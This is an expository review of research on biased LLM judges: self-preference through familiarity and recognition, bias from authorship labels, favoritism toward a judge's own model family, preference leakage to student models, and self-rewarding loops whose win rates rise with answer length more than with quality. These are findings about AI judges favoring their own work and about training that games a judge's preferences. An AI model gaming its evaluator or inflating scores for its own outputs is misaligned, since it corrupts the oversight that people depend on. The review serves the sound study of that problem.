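Suppose a judge reads two four-token answers. It gives the tokens of answer A probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, which multiply to 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4, so the judge was about as uncertain as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. It gives the tokens of answer B probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/8, for a perplexity of 8. Answer A is more familiar to the judge because its perplexity is lower. Since a model mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, its own text tends to have a low perplexity when the same model reads it.

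*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested whether judges overrate familiar text, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For each of six open models acting as judges, the researchers calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers (text is more predictable to a model when its perplexity is lower). They then grouped the pairs by that difference and compared the judge's choices in each group with the human votes, which accounts for the possibility that people also prefer low-perplexity answers because they are better. Four of the six judges (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B) favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later.

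Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. All six models also had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on other models' answers. The researchers concluded that self-preference stems from a preference for familiar text, regardless of who wrote it.

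The evidence linking self-preference to familiarity has two gaps. First, GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges measured. It agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer and 42.5% when they preferred the other one. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the familiarity test leaves it out. Second, oasst-pythia-12B overrated familiar text but slightly underrated its own answers, so something else can evidently outweigh familiarity.

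In one comparison, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first stated that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo just gave a list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model favors answers that follow its own policies on how to respond, such as stating a limitation first.

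Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. Their judges decided whether outputs met individual criteria, many of which a program could check. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed failures by models outside its family, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the ratio across nine open-weight judges was 1.48 on programming tasks, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on instruction-following. A clear bias therefore remained in programming, but the match on perplexity was loose, because a judge's own outputs could still be the most familiar ones within that quarter.

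### Recognizing its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. Recognition here means only that a model can pick out its own text more often than chance, not that it has any concept of itself.

In one study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the better summary. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the recognition task, using pairs from 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90%. This training never showed the models which summary was better, but models with higher recognition scores also preferred their own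 summaries more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, the team trained other copies on different tasks. Some learned to pick the summary that was longer, was more readable or had more vowels. Others learned to answer at random or to give the same answer every time. These copies fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning did not create the link by itself.

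Reduced sensitivity to presentation order could also explain these results. The recognition and preference scores are each the model's average confidence in its own summary over the two orders of presentation. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of cases when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%, which pulls both scores toward 0.5. If a model mildly favors its own summaries and becomes less sensitive to order, both scores would rise even if recognition had no influence on preference. After training on 500 articles from the XSum news dataset, the correlation across individual pairs between recognizing a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

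Pombal and colleagues later asked their nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, then split the judges' own outputs by the answer:

| Task | Ratio when the judge claimed the output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Instruction-following | 1.16 | 1.09 |

In programming, the judges favored only the outputs they attributed to themselves. This is the strongest evidence that recognition causes the preference, but a judge's assessment of an output could instead influence whether it attributes that output to itself. If a judge tends to attribute outputs to itself when it finds them correct, those outputs will also be the ones whose errors it has missed.

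A more direct test is to remove some of the clues to who wrote the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, altered features such as word choice, and DeepSeek-V3 then chose its own wrong answers less often. Some bias remained, and when two answers expressed different opinions, judges could still tell which was theirs without the stylistic clues. Mahbub and Feng argue that rewording cannot remove self-preference completely, because a judge would still rely on its own beliefs about what is correct.

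Some of what rewording reduces may not be self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran comparisons from this work with their control, in which another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's. Llama-4-Scout still favored its own wrong answers, by 6 to 8 points depending on the opponent. Against every opponent, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers, so they had no self-preference for the rewording to remove.

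### Being told who wrote it

Labeling an output as the judge's own can have the same effect as the judge recognizing it. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labeling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On the XSum news dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labeled as theirs. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for Llama 2, or on the other news dataset, CNN/DailyMail.

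*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested how labels affect judges when the material has no writing style to recognize. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated this 30 times. Although the models wrote no text, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

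Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge left an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to zero without two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. But the effect varied widely when the analysis allowed it to differ by judge, which suggests that some judges favored their own selections and others marked them down.

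For the labeled test, the team paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one another model's. The judge then rated each selection twice over, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. Who had really made the selection had no measurable effect. The table gives the change from the unlabeled rating for some of the judges:

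| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

Six of the ten judges, including Gemini and Qwen3.6-Plus, raised their ratings when work was labeled as their own and lowered them when it was labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

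The effect also depends on what the judge is rating. In a second experiment, the same models rated research proposals on a 10-point scale after another model had standardized their writing style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues' unlabeled result is weaker evidence against familiarity than they think. They reason that each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every selection drew on the same prewritten sentences, which removed most of the differences in wording that perplexity measures, and a model may often choose a story element without finding its sentence especially predictable. The experiment does show that a label can bias a judge when the text is identical, which familiarity cannot explain.

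### Models that make the same mistakes

Judges also favor models that resemble them in what they get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this resemblance with *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), which they calculate from multiple-choice answers:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

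Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their accuracies stayed the same but their mistakes were unrelated. Without adjusting for it, any two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 49 questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 9. Each question has three wrong options, so they would pick the same one on about 3 of those 9. They would therefore agree on about 52% of the questions by chance.

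Suppose both models are right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and they pick the same wrong option on 16 of those 20. They agree on 76 questions, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. If they picked the same wrong option on only 4 of the 20, CAPA would be 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models do not count as disagreeing completely when their top choices differ.

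Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each judge tended to mark more answers correct when the model was more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

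The figure of 0.84 overstates the effect of similarity, because weak models tend to be less similar to a strong judge and also deserve lower scores. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, and all nine were statistically significant. Similarity therefore accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy does not explain.

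Repeated errors could also produce much of this correlation. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model would pass that model's wrong answer, just as it can pass its own. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Choosing a judge from another developer does not reliably avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the models being compared came from different developers.

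### Models from the same family

Models in one family often share training data and methods, so their outputs should be familiar to one another and contain some of the same mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much judges favor their own family. The design was *fully crossed*, meaning that every judge rated every possible pairing. Judges from four families compared answers from the same four families to 194 prompts, with each of the six pairings shown in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. The researchers state that no model judged its own answers.

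The design lets them hold the answers fixed and change only the judge. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a verdict that changed with the order as half a win:

| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
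| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The average is 6.7 points. Looking at one judge at a time would have been misleading. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers slightly less. Both judges favored their own family equally, but these gaps differed because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest.

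Differences in quality that the judges missed are unlikely to explain the result. Adding human verdicts to the analysis hardly changed the same-family effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. The 6.7-point estimate may be too low, because 55.4% of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers, and counting those as ties removes any family preference they contain. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the effect was 21.1 points, but these pairs come disproportionately from certain judges, so the figure is not a corrected estimate.

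The study also gives the best evidence so far on how much familiarity contributes to judges' preference for related models. The judge's average probability per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from its own model family and about 4 for other answers. A same-family judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before adjustment for perplexity and about 12% after. On the log-odds scale used in the study, the adjustment reduced the effect by 61%. The researchers do not treat this as the share of the effect caused by familiarity, because shared training data could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more appealing for other reasons. They also measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

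#### Favoritism under objective criteria

Family preference can be much larger when a judge has to find errors. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, 20 times its rate of 1.9% for failures by unrelated models. For failures by GPT-OSS-120B, its open-weight relative, GPT-5's rate was 12 times the unrelated rate. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the ratio was 6 for its own failures and 9 for GPT-5's, so it was more lenient toward its stronger relative than toward itself.

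Some of this leniency arises because stronger models fail in subtler ways. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's, though with wide margins of error. Style should matter little in a pass-or-fail judgment, so part of the cause may be that GPT-5 repeats its errors when judging. The perplexity and recognition tests covered only open-weight judges, so they provide no evidence about what caused GPT-5's bias.

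Not every family behaves like this. On medical conversations, both Llama 4 judges were stricter with their own and each other's failures than with those of unrelated models. A very lenient judge can be biased and still have a ratio near 1. On instruction-following, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own.

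#### What relatives inherit

A family name is only a rough guide to which models a judge will favor. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that handle both images and text score their own and one another's captions for 4,500 images. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each caption writer's average score, they found that all 12 models favored their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also scored two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. LLaVA-NeXT reuses training data from LLaVA-1.5, as well as the component that links LLaVA-1.5's image and language parts. LLaVA-OneVision was trained on image descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model had written.

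Koyama and colleagues suggest that this shared material causes the preference, though they did not test this by training a version without it. They also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers. Because the developers do not disclose all their training data, the researchers could not determine whether the models have a common source.

### What familiarity would do in a loop

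Suppose a training judge compares two equally good answers and prefers the one with lower perplexity. Training then makes that answer more probable relative to the other, so the next model writes more text that is familiar to the judge. The judge scores the new model higher although its answers are no better. In the identity from the first section, this raises the bias b, not the gold score Q. If the model is its own judge, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, training also makes the chosen style more familiar to the judge in the next round. No experiment described here tracked a judge's perplexity over several rounds, so this remains a prediction.

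Hiding the author's name would prevent the rating changes that Chae and colleagues produced with labels, which is useful wherever a prompt tells a model that it is reviewing its own work. But it would not stop the judge from favoring familiar text, because the judge's perplexity depends on the words of the answer, which stay the same. Having another model reword the answers could make them less familiar while leaving any mistakes that the judge shares. A judge from another model family would probably also find the text less familiar, but it might still make the same mistakes.

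Awuni and colleagues recommend recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer. In a self-labeling loop, a developer could do this every round with the same judge and prompts. If the answers' perplexity under the judge keeps falling and the judge's score keeps rising while the gold score stays flat, the model is probably learning the wording the judge favors.

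## How a labeler's preferences reach the model trained on its data

A judge can also encounter its own style in text that another model wrote. Suppose GPT-4o writes the answers used to train a smaller model. GPT-4o is then the labeler, and the smaller model is its *student*. The student learns GPT-4o's phrasing and layout along with the content. If GPT-4o later judges the student, it may overrate answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They use the term for the inflation of a model's score that occurs because its training data came from the judge or a related model.

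### Three labelers and six students

Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, producing six student models. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes a model more likely to reproduce the example answers. They started from versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training often uses text from other models.

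The three labelers then judged the Mistral students against each other, two at a time, and did the same for the Qwen students, using AlpacaEval 2.0 and the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard. Both judges in a pair read the same answers, so any difference between their verdicts comes from the judges.

### The preference leakage score

For one student in a pair, let r be the win rate it gets from the related judge and u the win rate it gets from the other student's labeler. Their average is m = (r + u)/2. The student's leakage is

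(r − m) / m

and the preference leakage score is the average of this figure over the two students. Suppose the related judge gives a student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives it 38%, and the same holds for the other student. Then m is 50%, each student's leakage is (62 − 50)/50 = 24%, and the score is 24%.

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't always equal the gap between the judges in percentage points. If every comparison has a winner, it simplifies to (r − u) / [4m(1 − m)]. For evenly matched students this equals the gap, as in the example (62 − 38 = 24). For unequal students the same gap produces a higher score. On AlpacaEval, the judges' verdicts differed by 18.3 points for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and by 16.9 points for those of Llama and Gemini. The second pair still had the higher score, 19.8% against 18.4%, because Llama's student was much weaker than Gemini's.

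The score also combines the biases of two judges. In the example, the true win rate could be 50%, with each judge overstating its own student's win rate by 12 points. It could equally be 38%, with one judge accurate and the other overstating its student's win rate by 24 points. A developer who relies on one related judge needs to know which case is true, and can only find out from trusted labels. Li and colleagues collected human votes on 100 AlpacaEval questions. The first version of their paper reports that people gave GPT-4o's Mistral student 53% of the wins against Gemini's, while GPT-4o gave it 58.4% and Gemini gave it 40.2%. They concluded that Gemini favored its students most. With 100 questions, each human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

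### Closer relatives produce higher scores

The researchers varied the relationship between labeler and judge, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship of the labeler to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Labeler trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Labeler trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
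| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance conditions, the students of GPT-4o and Gemini wrote a second set of answers, and the researchers trained new copies of Mistral on them. The new models were not trained on any output from GPT-4o or Gemini, yet their scores were 82% and 94% as high as in the same-model condition. Putting an intermediate model between the judge and the student therefore removes little of the leakage.

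In the two family conditions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data, but other models judged. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series, judged in the first condition, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged in the second. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure of 2.8% to differences in design and training data. Weaker judging could also explain part of it, because two judges that choose at random give every student 50%, which produces a score of zero.

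The sizes of these scores are less certain than their direction. Rewording the judging prompt raised the same-model score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. The researchers report no significance test for the family conditions, and 2.8% is too small to distinguish from zero when rewording the prompt can move a score by 10 points.

Arena-Hard may show more leakage than AlpacaEval because it allows ties and AlpacaEval doesn't. This is a simpler explanation than the one Li and colleagues suggest, that Arena-Hard's questions are harder. The score gives neither student credit for a tie, which lowers m and so inflates the ratio. If each tie instead counts as half a win for both students, the same-model score on Arena-Hard falls from 28.7% to 17.7%, about the same as on AlpacaEval. Over the four pairs in the main experiment that include Gemini, this correction lowers the Arena-Hard average from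 26.1% to 16.8%, slightly below AlpacaEval's 18.8%.

### The pairs without leakage

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth labeler and judge. These are the scores for all six pairs, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Pair of labelers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
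| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A judge that scores its own student does not always inflate the result. Llama shows leakage only when paired with Gemini, and most of that leakage could come from Gemini. So a developer can't use 23.6% as a standard correction for every score from a related judge.

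A score near zero doesn't show that the judges are accurate, either, because any bias they share cancels out. On the 100 questions with human votes, people gave the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's labels 62% of the wins against the one trained on Llama's. GPT-4o gave it 67.8% and Llama gave it 72.1%. Both judges overrated the same student, and Llama overrated it more, even though its own student was the opponent. The sample is small, but it illustrates how two judges can be biased without raising the leakage score.

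The first version of the paper explained the null result by saying that GPT-4o favors Llama's students as well as its own. Some of the results support this explanation, which the revised version omits. Against Gemini's Mistral student on AlpacaEval, Llama's student won 43.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 39.5% when Llama judged. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different setting, where models shared a strong preference for model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own.

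### What the student picks up

Li and colleagues tested how much labeler-written text it takes to cause leakage. They kept the training set at 30,000 examples and replaced between 30% and 90% of the labeler's answers, in some runs with human-written answers and in others with answers from a mixture of other models. The score rose roughly in proportion to the labeler's share, and they found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

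The size of the student matters less than the two versions of the paper suggest. The first version compared only Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B and reported more leakage in larger students. The second tested 13 students from three model families and reported more leakage in smaller ones. Among the Llama 3 students, for example, the leakage score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. The second version suggests that small models learn mostly surface features such as format. The differences between sizes are smaller than the effect of rewording the judging prompt.

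The judges could not reliably identify their own students, the models trained on their data. When asked which of two answers came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. The researchers then trained BERT, a small and much older language model, to sort answers by student. It chose correctly among three students 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the answers do differ clearly by labeler. BERT had an advantage because it learned from labeled examples and the judges had none. Llama's 29.8% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may be able to tell the students apart but credit their answers to the wrong one.

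In *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of model-written descriptions of emotions, a classifier based on word frequencies was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of seven systems had written a text. When two descriptions were compared, a rule that used only their sources predicted the preferred one almost as well as judges trained on the text.

To find out which marks the judges respond to, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time:

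| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini but lowered it by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. The paper calls the effect of wording minor, which fits Llama and Gemini but not GPT and Gemini, where it lowered the score by more than a third. Part of each drop may come from the rewriting itself, because the same model rewrote every answer and probably made them sound more alike. A rewrite that kept all three features would have tested this.

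Leakage also varied by type of question, from 7.7% for mathematics, where a definite answer leaves less room for a judge's preferences, to 31.4% for programming. Li and colleagues class programming as subjective, but a developer can check many programming answers by running the code instead of relying on a judge.

### Correcting a related judge

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the bias of one judge, GPT-4, on pairs of answers with human verdicts. They measured its *error bias*, which is how often GPT-4 chose the answer from its side when people had preferred the other one, minus how often it rejected the answer from its side when people had preferred it. A value of zero means that the errors favor neither side.

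| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Instruction to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One fixed correction for all items | 20.7 |
| Correction estimated from similar held-out items | 7.3 |

Telling the judge to be fair did not help, and applying the same correction to every item made the results worse. Only contextual calibration, a correction fitted to similar held-out items, had a large effect. Using it requires suitable held-out data for each kind of task. A judge that chooses at random has zero error bias, so the drop to 7.3 doesn't by itself show that the verdicts became more accurate.

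It is unclear how much of this test concerns preference leakage. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and the appendix adds that the other came from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the test measures ordinary self-preference, because GPT-4 is choosing between its own answer and its student's.

A more direct remedy is to exclude models in the labeler's family from judging. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models trained on larger models' output, used three judges from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral and excluded any from the teacher's or student's family.

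### A test that found no leakage

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, looked for leakage while building a coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training examples. The researchers trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them, and five judges scored the six resulting models on 200 held-out scenarios. If Claude's style leaked, a Claude judge should have become more generous relative to the other judges as the amount of Claude-written data grew. No judge met the researchers' criterion for favoring models because of the source of their training data.

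This is weak evidence against leakage. All six models had trained entirely on Claude's text, and 1,000 examples may be enough to learn its style, in which case more would add little. Li and colleagues compared students of different labelers, whereas this study had only one labeler and no expert grades to check whether the judges shared a bias toward all six models.

### Passing on text and passing on preferences

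In the main experiment, students copied answers that the labeler had written. In many self-labeling loops, the labeler only judges answers that the student wrote. Li and colleagues tested this case too:

1. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written conversations.
2. The resulting model wrote two answers to each prompt.
3. GPT-4o picked the better answer in each pair, and Gemini separately did the same.
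4. The researchers trained one student on each labeler's choices with DPO, the method Yuan and colleagues used in their loop.

The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the labelers' written answers. In a third condition, where the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and put four of the labeler's answers in the prompt as examples, the score was −2.7%.

The difference likely arises because a written answer gives the student a direct example of the labeler's wording, layout and length, while a preference records only which of two answers the labeler ranked higher. Both of those answers are in the student's own style, so training on preferences can make some of the student's existing habits more common but provides no examples of the labeler's habits.

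Li and colleagues instead credit the training method, citing evidence that models memorize less of their data under pairwise training than under SFT. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because they changed the text, the method and the starting model at the same time.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, kept the text the same and varied the method. A Qwen2.5-7B model wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy, told in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, scored five sequences per prompt by how much more probable that instruction made them. The researchers then trained the writer on the top-scoring sequences with SFT, or on pairs of the highest and lowest with DPO. They also trained models on the reversed labels and measured how far apart the two versions ended up in their stated liking for the animal:

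| Animal | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 |

DPO passed on at least as much of the judge's preference as SFT did, and far more for two animals. The comparison is imperfect because DPO used up to 30,000 examples and SFT up to 10,000. Still, it suggests that leakage was low in Li and colleagues' preference condition because the training data lacked text written by the labeler, and that DPO itself does little to prevent leakage.

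#### Why 5.2% may understate the risk in a loop

Li and colleagues ran the preference condition for one round, with one student model and one pair of labelers. Their student, Mistral, had also learned from human-written conversations, so it had little in common with its labelers at the start. When a model labels its own answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, a preference for familiar wording could reinforce the model's own style without any outside text.

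Preferences may also transfer more easily when the labeler and the model trained on its data share the same underlying model. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, small models wrote invented syllables or numbers and trained only on the scores of a judge, which was a version of the same model with a preference for one animal. In 17 of the 46 combinations of model, animals and type of text tested, the trained model's preference moved detectably toward the judge's animal. With judges from another model family, none of the 46 combinations showed a detectable shift. The transfer also disappeared in the two combinations where the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favorite animals.

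The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and few showed up in the student's answers. These judges also scored text by its probability, whereas judges in most loops write out a verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues had the prompted judge state its choice instead, the expected transfer did not appear. The experiments show that a judge's scores can pass an unrelated trait to the student, but not that this is a large source of bias in ordinary loops.

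#### Which preferences carry over to new prompts

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined what a student model learns when a judge grades its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for declining to answer.

A judge's individual mistakes mostly affected only the questions on which it had made them. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. A developer who evaluates a self-labeling loop on its training prompts could therefore see a large inflation in scores that mostly disappears on new prompts.

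Preferences about the form of an answer did carry over. When the researchers rewarded long answers, the students gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A related judge that gives higher scores to long answers would reward that change on any set of prompts.

A labeler's tendency to reject answers to a whole category of questions also carried over to the trained model. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama declined to answer 98% of the 187 questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. To check the cause, the researchers took another grader, about as lenient as the answer key, and changed only its verdicts on the 12 training answers. Llama declined 5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly when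 all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

Transferring a labeler's preferences to a student can raise the student's score under a related judge while making the student worse. If the judge would reject a correct capital, declining to answer raises the student's score by half a point under that judge but lowers it by half a point under the answer key. After Llama was trained with the strict Qwen judge, its true score on new questions from the same dataset fell from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100.

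Labels can pass on a labeler's opinions as well as its answering habits. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that student models trained only on task data labeled by their teacher moved toward the teacher's value preferences. The result held for every student and task dataset tested.

A loop that passes on only judgments should therefore transmit less of the labeler's preferences than one that passes on text, and what it transmits should be mainly general habits, such as response length or a reluctance to answer certain questions. Whether these habits build up over repeated rounds may depend on the training method. When Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round, the effect of the judge's preference grew for all three animals under SFT and shrank for all three under DPO.

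## Why scores can rise faster than quality as the loop repeats

A judge's scores can rise faster than quality even if the judge never changes. Each round of a self-labeling loop makes the answers the judge picked more probable, so any feature the judge overrates becomes more common. As more answers contain that feature, the average score overstates quality by a larger amount.

### Rising win rates and longer answers

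Yuan and colleagues had evidence for their gains beyond the rising AlpacaEval win rate. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the score rose from 6.78 for M1 to 7.25 for M3. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and later models beat a baseline by wider margins. The model also became a slightly better judge, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% of pairs for M1 to 81.7% for M3.

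Over the same rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. M3 did no better than M1 on tests with answer keys, where length itself doesn't raise the score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, M3 got 57.7% right and M1 got 60.3%. Yuan and colleagues note that the loop's prompts had little to do with these tests, so the results don't show that the gains in conversation weren't real. They left open how much of the improvement came from length, and whether their loop could lead to reward hacking.

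Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reran the method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They reported the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
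| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate rose in every round, but the length-controlled rate rose by about 3 points in the first round and then lost almost all of that gain in the next two. A developer looking only at the ordinary win rate would have kept training after the model had stopped improving.

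The evaluating judge was a GPT-4 model, independent of Mistral, but it could still reward the longer answers because it shared the training judge's preference for length.

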